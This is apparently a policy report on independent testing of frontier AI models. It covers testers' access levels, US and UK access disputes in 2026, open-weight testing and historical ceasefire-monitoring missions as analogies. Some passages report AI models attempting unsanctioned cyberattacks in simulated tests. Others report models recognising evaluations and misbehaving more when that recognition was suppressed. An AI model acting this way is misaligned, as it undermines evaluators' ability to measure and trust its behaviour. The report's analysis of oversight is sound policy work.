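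It also matters who can dismiss an assessor. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher, reportedly accusing them of leaking information. Aschenbrenner says he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, and had already annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns, including those he took to the board, didn't lead to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. These were employees, and companies do need to protect secrets. But if a developer could remove an embedded assessor in the same way, readers would wonder after every departure whether the assessor had found something, even when the dismissal was fair. A contract could avoid this by leaving the decision to whoever pays the assessor.

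A neutral state could do that job more easily than it could build a laboratory to match UK AISI's. It could collect fees from developers or governments, choose an evaluator for each model by lot, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a share of the tests. It would need to be good at keeping accounts and resisting pressure, which Switzerland plausibly is. The pool of evaluators would be small, and most would have past ties to American developers, but the developer would no longer choose among them. Developers would have to agree to this arrangement, and a developer that expects a bad result has little reason to agree.

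## Access: who can give or withhold a model

Even a tester that both Washington and Beijing would believe needs access to a model, meaning the permission and technical means to test it. Access comes in several levels, and the more a developer allows, the more a tester can find out.

### What each level lets a tester find

At a minimum, a developer can let testers send queries and read the replies, as a customer does. This works well for testing safeguards, because testers see what customers will get, but poorly for measuring what the model can do. If the model fails to produce a working cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether it lacked the skill, refused, or was blocked by a classifier (a separate filter that stops dangerous exchanges). The developer can also usually read the queries, which is a problem for a government whose questions, such as those about nerve agents, are secret.

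A developer can go further and supply a version with some safeguards switched off. UK AISI had this kind of access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute turned off the classifiers that would have blocked an attack, so that it could see what the model attempted. Leaving them on would have tested the classifiers more than the model, and classifiers can fail or be left out by someone who steals the weights. Other language models simulated the surroundings, so nothing real was at risk. Astra made attacks that nobody had asked for, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

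The deepest access is to the model's internals. Testers can retrain the model slightly to see whether a hidden ability emerges, or they can examine and change the numerical activity inside it while it works, which they cannot do by sending queries. This access offers the most promising way to test models that notice they are in a test. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reduced the internal activity they associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

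Adan and colleagues draw on work by Stephen Casper and others, who argued that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. They also use AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators, which makes open-ended queries the minimum and access to a model's internals the ideal. AEF-1 also calls for enough time and computing power, and for freedom to choose the methods and present the results. Developers have not agreed to give testers any of this routinely. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's code of practice for developers asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. A developer could therefore offer a neutral tester a week of ordinary queries and truthfully claim to have cooperated.

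### Two permissions

An outsider needs permission from both the developer and the developer's home state to test an unreleased model. The developer holds the weights and can refuse for any reason, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding a bad result. The home state can forbid a willing developer from sharing the model. States usually say nothing, and developers treat silence as permission, so the need for the state's permission was easy to overlook until 2026.

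Suppose, for illustration, that a developer agrees to a test with probability 0.9, its home state agrees with probability 0.7, and the decisions are independent. The tester then gets the model 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time. But a neutral leader wants a matched pair of models, one from each rival state. If the same figures hold on both sides, it gets both models 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%, of the time, even though each of the four parties would probably agree.

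With these figures, a neutral leader should focus on the governments. If they became as willing as the developers, the chance of getting the pair would rise to 66%, compared with only 49% if the developers always agreed.

The decisions probably do affect each other. This hardly matters within one country, because with these figures the chance that both parties agree is between 60% and 70%. It matters much more between countries, where the tester would get both models 63% of the time if the two sides always reached the same decision, but the chance could fall as low as 26% if one side tended to refuse when the other agreed. A leader might align the decisions by offering to take both models or neither, so that each government gets a test of its rival's model in return for its consent. The drawback is that a single refusal would prevent both tests.

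### American limits on foreign access

The American government began to use its power over access on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models with advanced hacking abilities. Under its voluntary scheme, developers can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). In May, Trump had backed out of signing a similar draft because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

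Under the order, developers and the government then choose together which "trusted partners" receive a model early, California Insider reports. RUSI objects that the American government looks first and uses a classified threshold to decide which models the scheme covers, so outsiders can't check the criteria. A foreign tester could presumably become a trusted partner, but only with the American government's approval.

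Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation and ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls. Mythos 5 went back first to a group of American organisations, under a separate approval, and Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return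 and Fallout*.

As worded, the June directive would have covered most arrangements for foreign testing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that such controls can cover queries through an interface and use by foreign staff. A Swiss tester would therefore have needed an exemption to query Fable 5, whether from Geneva or from Anthropic's San Francisco office. A neutral body could still have written a test for an American institute to run, if the American government allowed the results to be released.

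According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release.

### The dispute over British access

UK AISI gets models through voluntary agreements, and no British law obliges a developer to hand one over. The American institute started in the same position. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with it in August 2024 were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). By the summer of 2026, however, developers knew that the American government could shut down a product in an evening, and the British government had no comparable power over them.

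Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and UK AISI did not receive it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. It also cites a Financial Times report that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic described the model in its announcement as available only to a set of American organisations, and wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access.

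That doesn't fully explain the decision. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI could test it. The American government may have asked for the change, and Anthropic may also have been cautious for its own reasons. In August it had paused some outside hacking evaluations after models misbehaved in them, and UK AISI had itself reported unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. Such caution would explain why a foreign laboratory that tests hacking didn't get the new model, but it explains less well why American organisations did.

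Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had written on 7 September to press for a meeting that the committee had first requested in July. De Zoete said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, which gives a fuller account of the letter, reports him saying that the institute still received some of the world's most capable models before release. This was less access than Britain had been used to.

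On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, in a story carried by Business Standard. Burnham had met Trump in New York on 22 September, the same week he was presenting Britain to the UN as an honest broker.

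A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. He said the government had made the request "because they're American companies" and that this was its policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The reason is sensible, if limited, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software can also find them in American government software, and officials want to repair those flaws before more people have the model.

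The White House had asked for American agencies to test models first. Some outlets called this a ban, and in practice it could have had the same effect. If American agencies used all 30 days before a release, UK AISI could not test the model before release unless the developer delayed the launch. The request was informal, so the developers could in theory have ignored it. Enikos describes their choice as one between withholding models from a well-resourced tester and annoying the Trump White House. Anthropic had particular reason to avoid annoying the White House, because it had lost the use of its two best models for part of June.

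The American government then reversed its policy. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. The next day he confirmed that Britain would keep its access, and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

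The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan named one model the institute was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This confirms less than it seems to, because Politico had reported that the request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Ministers also never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

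Better evidence came on 1 December, when the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, both run with their cyber safeguards disabled (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). So OpenAI was giving Britain much more access than a customer gets, although a developer can do that either before or after a release. The institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models, which should show whether they give it as much access.

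### Would a country outside the alliance do better?

The dispute is both encouraging and embarrassing for a country that wants to be a broker. Britain recovered its position less than three weeks after the story broke, largely because its ministers could talk to the right people in Washington, but it had to ask. British officials played down the damage while the request stood, which was probably wise diplomacy. However, a Chinese official watching them might reasonably have wondered how freely Britain would criticise an American model the following month.

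Access can also become tied to unrelated disputes. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a suggestion by Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less. He wasn't speaking for the government, but a government could make the same link. The article also gives the mildest reading of Anthropic's refusal, that withholding one model may be a single decision and not a policy. The White House request made that reading harder to accept, though the reversal made it somewhat easier again.

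Switzerland would probably have had less access to American models than Britain. The stated reason for the September request, to secure American systems first, applies to every foreign tester. Britain gained access despite the request through personal contacts, an old alliance and a laboratory whose findings American developers use. Switzerland has good relations with Washington, but it has no comparable intelligence partnership and no record of testing these models.

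Legal power is another possible route to access. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, and developers want European customers. RUSI reports that developers are nevertheless reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Its powers also apply only to developers. If the US government forbade an American company to share a model, the company would face conflicting legal orders and might respond by not selling the model in Europe. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and artists' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 episode by calling for mandatory independent testing, but a British law would run into the same difficulty.

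A country outside the alliance might gain enough access in Beijing to make up for having less in Washington. If an ally of the United States has a 90% chance of getting an American model and a 10% chance of getting a comparable Chinese one, and the two are independent, it has a 9% chance of getting both. A neutral country does better if its chance of getting each model is above 30%. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate the disagreement, which is about whether neutrality gains more trust in Beijing than it loses in Washington. There is now some evidence about access to American models but almost none about access to Chinese ones, since no Chinese developer is publicly known to have given an unreleased model to any foreign government's tester.

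If the aim is to find dangers in the most capable models rather than to compare the two countries, the ally looks much better. Most of those models are American, and Britain has access to many of them.

### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

Who tests a model depends on more than permission. In the Network's pilot and the multilingual part of its second exercise, the models had public weights, so any member with enough computers could have run them. In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues looked at what each member actually did.

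They made 29 records, one for each of the ten member institutes in each of the three exercises, except that the United States has none for the third. To capture how far each institute shaped the test, they coded whether it led, contributed new parts such as tasks or scoring methods, or only translated, annotated and analysed. They separately coded whether it ran the main tests, ran its own tests, or had no recorded runs. They classed an institute that led as "lead", one that ran models without leading as "executing", and one with any other recorded role as "contributing". The pilot's report names only its three leads, so the other seven members' roles in it are "undocumented".

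| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it, but Australia ran models twice without leading. Kenya's role in design grew. It annotated and analysed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and was one of only two non-leading members to write new tasks for the third. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, only Kenya did not run a model.

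Canada is rich and has some of the world's best-known AI researchers, yet its recorded role was translating, annotating and analysing, much like Kenya's. That makes lack of money a less convincing explanation. Adan and colleagues conclude that the way members divide the work matters as well as national income. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand.

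The study has limits, most of them stated in the paper. It relies on published documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, so "none recorded" doesn't mean that an institute did nothing. The documents also can't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models, and either may have preferred to specialise. Three researchers agreed the codes for the African projects by discussion, without calculating how often they had disagreed at first. The link the study draws between control of computers and independence comes partly from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of being independent.

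No member has yet led one of these exercises without running any models itself, so a neutral state that planned to do so would be trying something new. But three exercises are too few to show that a lead must run the models. Experienced institutes may simply be the ones that volunteer for both jobs.

### What the testers can spend

Britain appears to spend much more on testing than the United States, though the figures are hard to compare. Mint's column puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or very roughly $90 million. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in its first year, the 2024 financial year. At face value, the British budget is about nine times as large.

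The real gap is probably smaller. The two figures come from different years, and UK AISI's money also pays for research and grants. The American figure leaves out the work of other agencies, several of which have testing roles under the June order. In September, Bloomberg called the British institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, which is surely too broad, since governments spend far more on building military AI than on testing AI. In October, Bloomberg narrowed this to the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Enikos calls the institute one of the best-resourced. The Next Web reports a claim that it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, which is consistent with the budgets but doesn't quantify the difference.

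Britain's larger testing budget did little for its access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold their models from the British tester until the less well-funded American agencies had finished. Matching Britain's budget would let a neutral state make good use of access, but the state would still need another way to get it.

### Testing open-weight models without permission

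A neutral tester can start with models whose weights are public, which it can download without asking a developer or a government. It also gets the deepest level of access, because it can inspect the model's internals and remove its safeguards, and nobody else sees its questions. Many leading Chinese models have public weights, so a laboratory in Geneva could test them thoroughly without help from the Chinese government.

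Open models are also close enough to the frontier to be worth testing. Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, said in June that they may be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). RUSI says some open models are approaching the best closed ones on hacking benchmarks, although closed models are still better at the hardest work. It also expects American restrictions to push other countries towards open models, which would give those countries more reason to want someone to test them.

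But five to seven months is a long time at the current pace. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated company network it used for the tests published in December. OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. If Strait's estimate still held, a tester with only open models in December would have been testing models roughly as capable as the best closed models from between May and July.

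A tester that relied on open weights would also have trouble being impartial. It could examine the internals of the Chinese models but could test most leading American ones only through their public interfaces. It would find more faults in the Chinese models, partly because it had examined them more closely, and the Chinese government could fairly object to any resulting ranking. The tester could limit itself to ordinary queries for every model, but it would then lose the main advantage of open weights.

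Timing is also a problem, because a test of published weights comes too late to change the release, though it can still show banks and hospitals what to prepare for. Until its weights are published, an open-weight model is as closed as any other, so testing it requires the same two permissions.

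## Consent: multinational missions that monitored ceasefires

Ceasefire monitors have long depended on the people they check to let them in, as AI testers do now. When two armies agree to stop fighting, they often invite outsiders to watch whether both keep their word. The monitors patrol, count weapons, investigate complaints and report what they find. They can't force their way into a barracks as a stronger army could, and they lack the legal right to enter that a treaty or the UN Security Council can give weapons inspectors. The parties consent when they sign the agreement, but monitors need their cooperation again at every roadblock, and often when the mandate comes up for renewal.

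Armies accept monitors for practical reasons. The political scientists Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher argue that monitors give each side more to lose by cheating, because they establish who broke the truce, and that they help both sides tell an accident from an attack. An army that intends to keep the truce benefits from both, but one that intends to break it may still accept monitors for the sake of appearances and then obstruct them.

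The leader's nationality matters because monitors learn where weapons are kept, and because the leader often makes the final decision on what counts as a violation. The leader's government may also have unrelated dealings with one of the parties. The monitoring mission in Sri Lanka lost most of its staff because of such dealings.

### Korea

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 banned both sides from reinforcing their armies. They could replace tired soldiers and worn-out weapons one for one, but only through five named ports of entry on each side. The *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (USC US-China Institute, 1953) made a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission with 20 inspection teams responsible for checking compliance. Ten teams were stationed at the ports, and ten mobile teams could investigate reported violations elsewhere.

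The commission had no single leader. The UN Command, the American-led force that had defended South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice defined neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet satellites. Because each pair supplied half the commission and half of every team, nobody could break a tie.

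*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) reports that inspectors in the North had to give two hours' notice and could not look at original documents. At Manpo railway station they checked about four trains a week, and the cargo always matched the North Korean figures exactly. Sven Grafström, who headed the Swedish delegation, inspected the station at Sinuiju in November 1953 with a party of about 30 and saw many boxes of apples. An adviser to the UN Command later wrote that there was strong evidence of aircraft entering the North by other routes.

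The mobile teams did little better. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of an airfield near Sinuiju, where it believed the North had smuggled in crated fighter planes. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit, and when the team arrived, it found no crates. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's log, which would have shown whether the fighters had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused. The commission could not agree on a conclusion, so it sent no report.

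Both sides obstructed the inspectors. Grafström complained that the UN Command was careless with its reports, and from April 1954 the teams in the South faced restrictions much like those in the North. South Korea's government had never considered the commission neutral. In January 1955 the American military commander in Korea proposed abolishing it. That August, demonstrators tried to storm one of the inspectors' compounds, and American soldiers held them back with tear gas. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said that month that the UN Command was obliged to protect the teams, according to a US Department of State *Editorial Note*.

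Sweden and Switzerland also thought the commission was useless, but they refused to walk out under American pressure because this would have strained their relations with China and the Soviet Union. American officials found this exasperating. In the US Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956), they considered the two countries unlikely, because of their neutrality, to press the Communist side by threatening to leave, which is about the only leverage a monitor has. Swiss and Swedish diplomacy had only reduced the number of fixed teams on each side from five to three.

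On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it would suspend inspections in the South. It complained that the North had filed 162 reports on weapons, none of which mentioned aircraft, while it had filed 1,969 itself. The US Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* describes the suspension as provisional, lasting as long as the other side was "in default". Another US Department of State *Editorial Note* records that the UN Command later compared itself to one party to a contract that the other had broken. Jonsson points out that the armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, so the suspension broke it too. The teams left the ports on both sides within two weeks. A year later the UN Command dropped the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 the United States deployed nuclear-capable missiles and artillery in the South.

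The commission survived and became more popular once it had stopped inspecting. Officers on both sides told Swedish delegates in the late 1950s that its presence helped to prevent another war. They were being polite, and they no longer had anything to hide from it, but a neutral party living on a front line may deter an attack a little. North Korea accepted the Czechs and Poles as neutral only while they were on its side, and after communism collapsed in Europe it forced out the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995.

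### Sri Lanka

Norway brokered a ceasefire in February 2002 between the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state. Norway also appointed the head of the monitoring mission, which had about 60 unarmed members from Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Iceland. They investigated complaints of ceasefire violations and ruled on each one.

The head of the mission had the final say on what the agreement meant. But according to the website Sri Lanka Brief, the agreement had no procedure for dealing with a party that ignored a ruling. Monitors who were kept out of a sensitive area could only complain. The agreement also did not define the front lines. More than once, government troops surrounded Tiger fighters in a place that both sides claimed, and being neutral did not help monitors determine who was trespassing.

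By the spring of 2007 the mission had blamed the Tigers for about 3,800 violations and the government for about 350. Impartial monitors can produce such a lopsided count if one side breaks the rules more often, but the count did not satisfy Sinhalese nationalists. They thought Norway favoured the Tigers because it had treated them as the government's equals in the peace talks. In 2003 President Chandrika Kumaratunga accused the Norwegian head of the mission of tipping off the Tigers about a naval operation, and Norway replaced him.

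The European Union did the most damage to the ceasefire monitoring mission in Sri Lanka when it put the Tamil Tigers on its list of terrorist organisations in May 2006. The Tigers responded by demanding that all monitors from EU countries leave by 1 September. This meant the Swedes, Finns and Danes, who made up roughly two-thirds of the mission and included its head. The Tigers objected to the monitors' nationality and did not have to show that any of them had made a mistake. Monitors from Norway and Iceland, which are not in the EU, stayed, and AsiaNews' *Senior peace adviser to the president resigns* reports that they were still the only observers when the mission closed.

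The Sri Lankan ceasefire had been in force only on paper since mid-2006, when both sides resumed major operations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sri Lanka*. Dawn's *S Lankan stance forces Nordic mission to leave* reports that the monitors seemed at first to deter abuses but became less effective as the parties hampered their access to the fighting. On 2 January 2008 the government gave the two weeks' notice that the agreement required for withdrawal. The mission existed only to monitor the ceasefire, so it had to end when the ceasefire did, as the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission's *To the people of Sri Lanka; Thank you and farewell!* (2008) explained on the mission's last day.

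Human Rights Watch (2008) called the mission "deeply flawed" but credited its monitors with helping to limit abuses against civilians. A partisan Tamil member of parliament claimed that the government had left the truce to get rid of witnesses, but the government had a simpler motive, since it thought it could win the war. It won in May 2009, after months in which tens of thousands of civilians probably died with few independent observers present.

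### Aceh

Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, had a separatist rebellion for almost 30 years. Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement ended it in August 2005 by signing an agreement in Helsinki that Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, had mediated. The rebels gave up their demand for independence in return for self-government, an amnesty and the right to form local parties.

The EU led the monitoring mission, with five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and contributions from Norway and Switzerland. Pieter Feith, a Dutch EU official, headed it, and his chief deputy was a Thai general. At its largest, the mission had about 230 unarmed staff. EU leadership suited both parties. Indonesia did not want the UN, which had organised the 1999 vote that led to East Timor's independence, and having ASEAN neighbours on the mission made it look less like a foreign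 intervention. The rebels, several of whose leaders had lived in exile in Sweden, wanted Europeans.

The agreement gave Feith more authority than the head of the Sri Lankan mission had. Feith could rule on disputes and contested amnesty cases, and the parties agreed in advance that his rulings would bind them. If he could not settle a dispute, Ahtisaari would. In practice, the mission settled most disagreements at regular meetings with both sides.

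The disarmament terms were specific enough for anyone to check. The rebels had promised to hand in 840 weapons in four stages between September and December 2005. After each stage, the government was to withdraw a share of the soldiers and police it had brought in from outside the province, so neither side had to give up much before seeing what the other did. The rebels handed in 1,018 weapons. The mission rejected 178 and accepted the other 840, which it cut up. The government disputed 71 of the accepted weapons but continued its withdrawals, which came to more than 30,000 soldiers and police.

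The mission stayed until December 2006, after the province had elected a former rebel as governor. Human rights groups complained that it had done little about past abuses or the truth commission promised in the agreement. That criticism is fair, but the war has not resumed.

### Ukraine

Of the five missions that relied on civilians, the one in Ukraine was the largest and had the most countries behind it. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, sent it in March 2014, which required every member's agreement. It was to gather facts, report on security and human rights, and encourage dialogue. After the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, it also monitored the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine and the withdrawal of heavy weapons.

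A Turkish diplomat, Ertuğrul Apakan, led the mission for its first five years, and another Turk succeeded him. Turkey belongs to NATO, but Russia accepted both men. By 2020 the mission had about 700 monitors, including Russians and Americans. They patrolled, used drones and cameras, and published a report almost every day.

The mandate promised safe access throughout the country, but armed men stopped patrols at checkpoints, and others jammed or shot at the mission's drones. Most of the refusals happened in territory held by Russian-backed forces. The monitors never had regular access to the stretch of the Russian border that Ukraine had lost, where outside weapons would have crossed. Mines also limited their movement, and in 2017 one destroyed a patrol vehicle and killed an American paramedic. The mission published the refusals, which embarrassed those responsible but did not gain the monitors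 access.

The mission usually reported the time and place of an explosion, and often the direction of fire, but avoided naming the side that had fired. This helped it keep the consent of all parties, but weakened the main benefit of monitoring, which is to deter cheating by identifying who did it.

In July 2020 the parties agreed on stricter ceasefire rules, and recorded violations fell sharply for some months before rising again. The mission had the same leader, powers and equipment before and after the agreement. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and then refused to extend the mission's mandate. The extension needed Russia's vote, so the mission ended on 31 March.

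### Sinai

The mission between Egypt and Israel has the least neutral leadership of these missions and has inspected for the longest. An earlier UN force in the Sinai peninsula relied on Egypt's consent alone. In May 1967 Egypt asked the force to leave its side of the border, the UN complied, and war broke out in June. The peace treaty of 1979 returned Sinai to Egypt on condition that it kept most of its army out of the areas near Israel. The treaty called for UN monitors, but the Soviet Union opposed the treaty and would have vetoed them.

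The United States, Egypt and Israel set up the Multinational Force and Observers outside the UN in 1981. Its director-general has always been an American, and the military commander comes from another country. The United States supplies an infantry battalion and the civilian observers, and it splits most of the cost with Egypt and Israel. The force began with more than 2,000 soldiers and now has a little over 1,000.

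Its observers check at least twice a month that troops and weapons stay within the treaty's limits, and must make an extra check within 48 hours if either country asks. They only report what they find, leaving the two governments to resolve any violations. The governments can also agree to exceed the limits, as they have done repeatedly since 2011 so that Egypt could fight Islamist militants in Sinai.

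Egypt and Israel have not fought each other since their 1979 peace treaty, but they still argue over troops. In 2025 the Israeli government reportedly asked Washington to press Egypt to reduce its forces in Sinai. To make that complaint, Israel needed accurate observers and a powerful country friendly to both sides, but it did not need the observers to be neutral.

### What explains the results

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Power" means an outsider's ability to reward the parties for complying or make them suffer for refusing.

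| Mission | Neutrality of the leader | Power behind the mission | Parties' own wish to comply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korea | Mixed; each side chose two countries | Very little; the great powers backed the parties | Low on limiting arms, higher on avoiding war | Inspections ended within three years; the armistice held |
| Sri Lanka | Fairly high, though Norway also mediated | Some, mostly aid | Moderate at first, gone by 2006 | Some protection for civilians, then war |
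| Aceh | High | Some, mostly aid and good relations | High | Disarmament and lasting peace |
| Ukraine | Moderate; a Turkish head and a shared organisation | Little over Russia | Low, with a brief improvement in 2020 | Good records, then invasion |
| Sinai | Low; American-led | High | High | No war since 1979 |

Neutrality fits the results worst. In 1953 Sweden and Switzerland had about as good a claim to neutrality as any country, but they couldn't inspect a train without North Korean help, while the American-led mission between Egypt and Israel succeeded. Still, the parties in Aceh and Sri Lanka clearly cared who the monitors were, and Indonesia might have refused any mission under the UN. They wanted a leader they could accept, which could be a neutral country or one that was useful to both sides, as the United States was to Egypt and Israel. This resembles Kydd's point that a mediator's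 interests matter more than its neutrality.

The parties' own wish to comply best fits the outcomes of these missions. The evidence for that wish has to predate the outcome, because a truce that lasted makes the parties look sincere in hindsight. In Aceh, the army had weakened the rebels since 2003, the tsunami of December 2004 had killed more than 160,000 people in the province, and the rebels dropped their demand for independence during the talks. Egypt wanted its territory back, and Israel wanted peace with the strongest Arab army. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the Tigers had walked out of peace talks in April 2003.

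Two agreements in Aceh, in 2002 and 2005, also come close to a controlled comparison. A private mediation centre in Geneva arranged the first, a truce in December 2002 with monitors from Thailand and the Philippines. It collapsed within six months. The rebels would not put their weapons into storage, and Indonesia declared martial law. The 2005 agreement covered the same province and parties, and its mission also had ASEAN monitors. The biggest change was in what the parties wanted, although the second agreement was also better because it settled the political question and gave the head of mission real authority. The drop in Ukrainian ceasefire violations in July 2020 also suggests that compliance depends largely on what the parties want.

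Power is harder to judge because it can change what the parties want. The United States has given Egypt and Israel billions of dollars a year since their peace treaty, and that money probably accounts for some of their sincerity. Aid doesn't always secure peace. At a conference in Tokyo in 2003, donors pledged about $4.5 billion to Sri Lanka and tied it to progress towards peace, but the war resumed. Power can also work against a mission, as it did in Korea, where the most powerful country involved ended the inspections.

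Five cases can't settle this. Even if each of the three factors could only be high or low, there would be eight combinations and only five missions to compare. The report uses these five because they are well known and differ from one another, so they don't show how often monitoring succeeds. Nobody can say whether Egypt and Israel would have kept the peace without observers.

Virginia Page Fortna's larger study, *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), gives more reason for optimism about monitors than these cases do. It examined ceasefires in civil wars that stopped between 1989 and 1999. Peacekeepers tended to go where peace was most fragile, yet peace lasted considerably longer where they went. Missions based on consent did at least as well as those with authority to use force. So outsiders seem to make a difference that the parties' own wishes don't explain. However, the study covers peacekeepers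 of all kinds and doesn't compare neutral leaders with partisan ones.

### What carries over to AI testing

Even if a developer and its home state both agree to a test, their consent can be nearly worthless in practice, as Korea shows. The inspectors at Manpo saw the trains that North Korea had announced. A developer could likewise choose which version of a model a tester sees, for how long, and with which safeguards on, and the results would always match the company's own. Testing only models that are about to go on sale would be like inspecting only the five ports of entry, because a company could use a more dangerous model internally without breaking any promise.

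The armistice let inspectors check weapons closely enough to make sure that nobody was bringing in reinforcements, but paragraph 42(c) did not let them examine any "secret designs". This is a sensible compromise for aircraft, because inspectors can count fighters without knowing how their engines work. It would be worse for AI, because limiting testers to queries protects the company's secrets but can also hide what the testers most need to find.

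Mixed observer teams in Korea reassured nobody, because half of each team could block a joint finding and the armistice treated reports by individual members as "information only". Shared observers are still the most tempting idea to borrow for AI testing, since each government would have someone of its own on the team. A joint test should probably let each half of the team publish its own conclusions from the same logs. Readers would still learn more from a split report than they did from the silence after the airfield inspection.

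The comparison with ceasefires is weaker when the parties are companies. A general who signs a ceasefire can order his troops to obey it, but a government that agrees to a test has to get private firms to cooperate, and those firms have launch dates and competitors. Still, governments hold more power over developers than over most rebels. The Sri Lankan government could never order the Tamil Tigers to open a camp, while the American government showed in June 2026 that it can make Anthropic change what it does within hours. If Washington and Beijing both wanted a test, getting their developers to cooperate would be easier than getting most rebels to.

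Software is also much easier to hide than an army. Tanks need trains and roads, and a drone can photograph them. A developer can secretly copy a model and alter the copy, and a tester who saw the original would not know. A digital fingerprint of the weights can prove that two files are identical, but only if the tester is allowed to fingerprint the model customers actually use.

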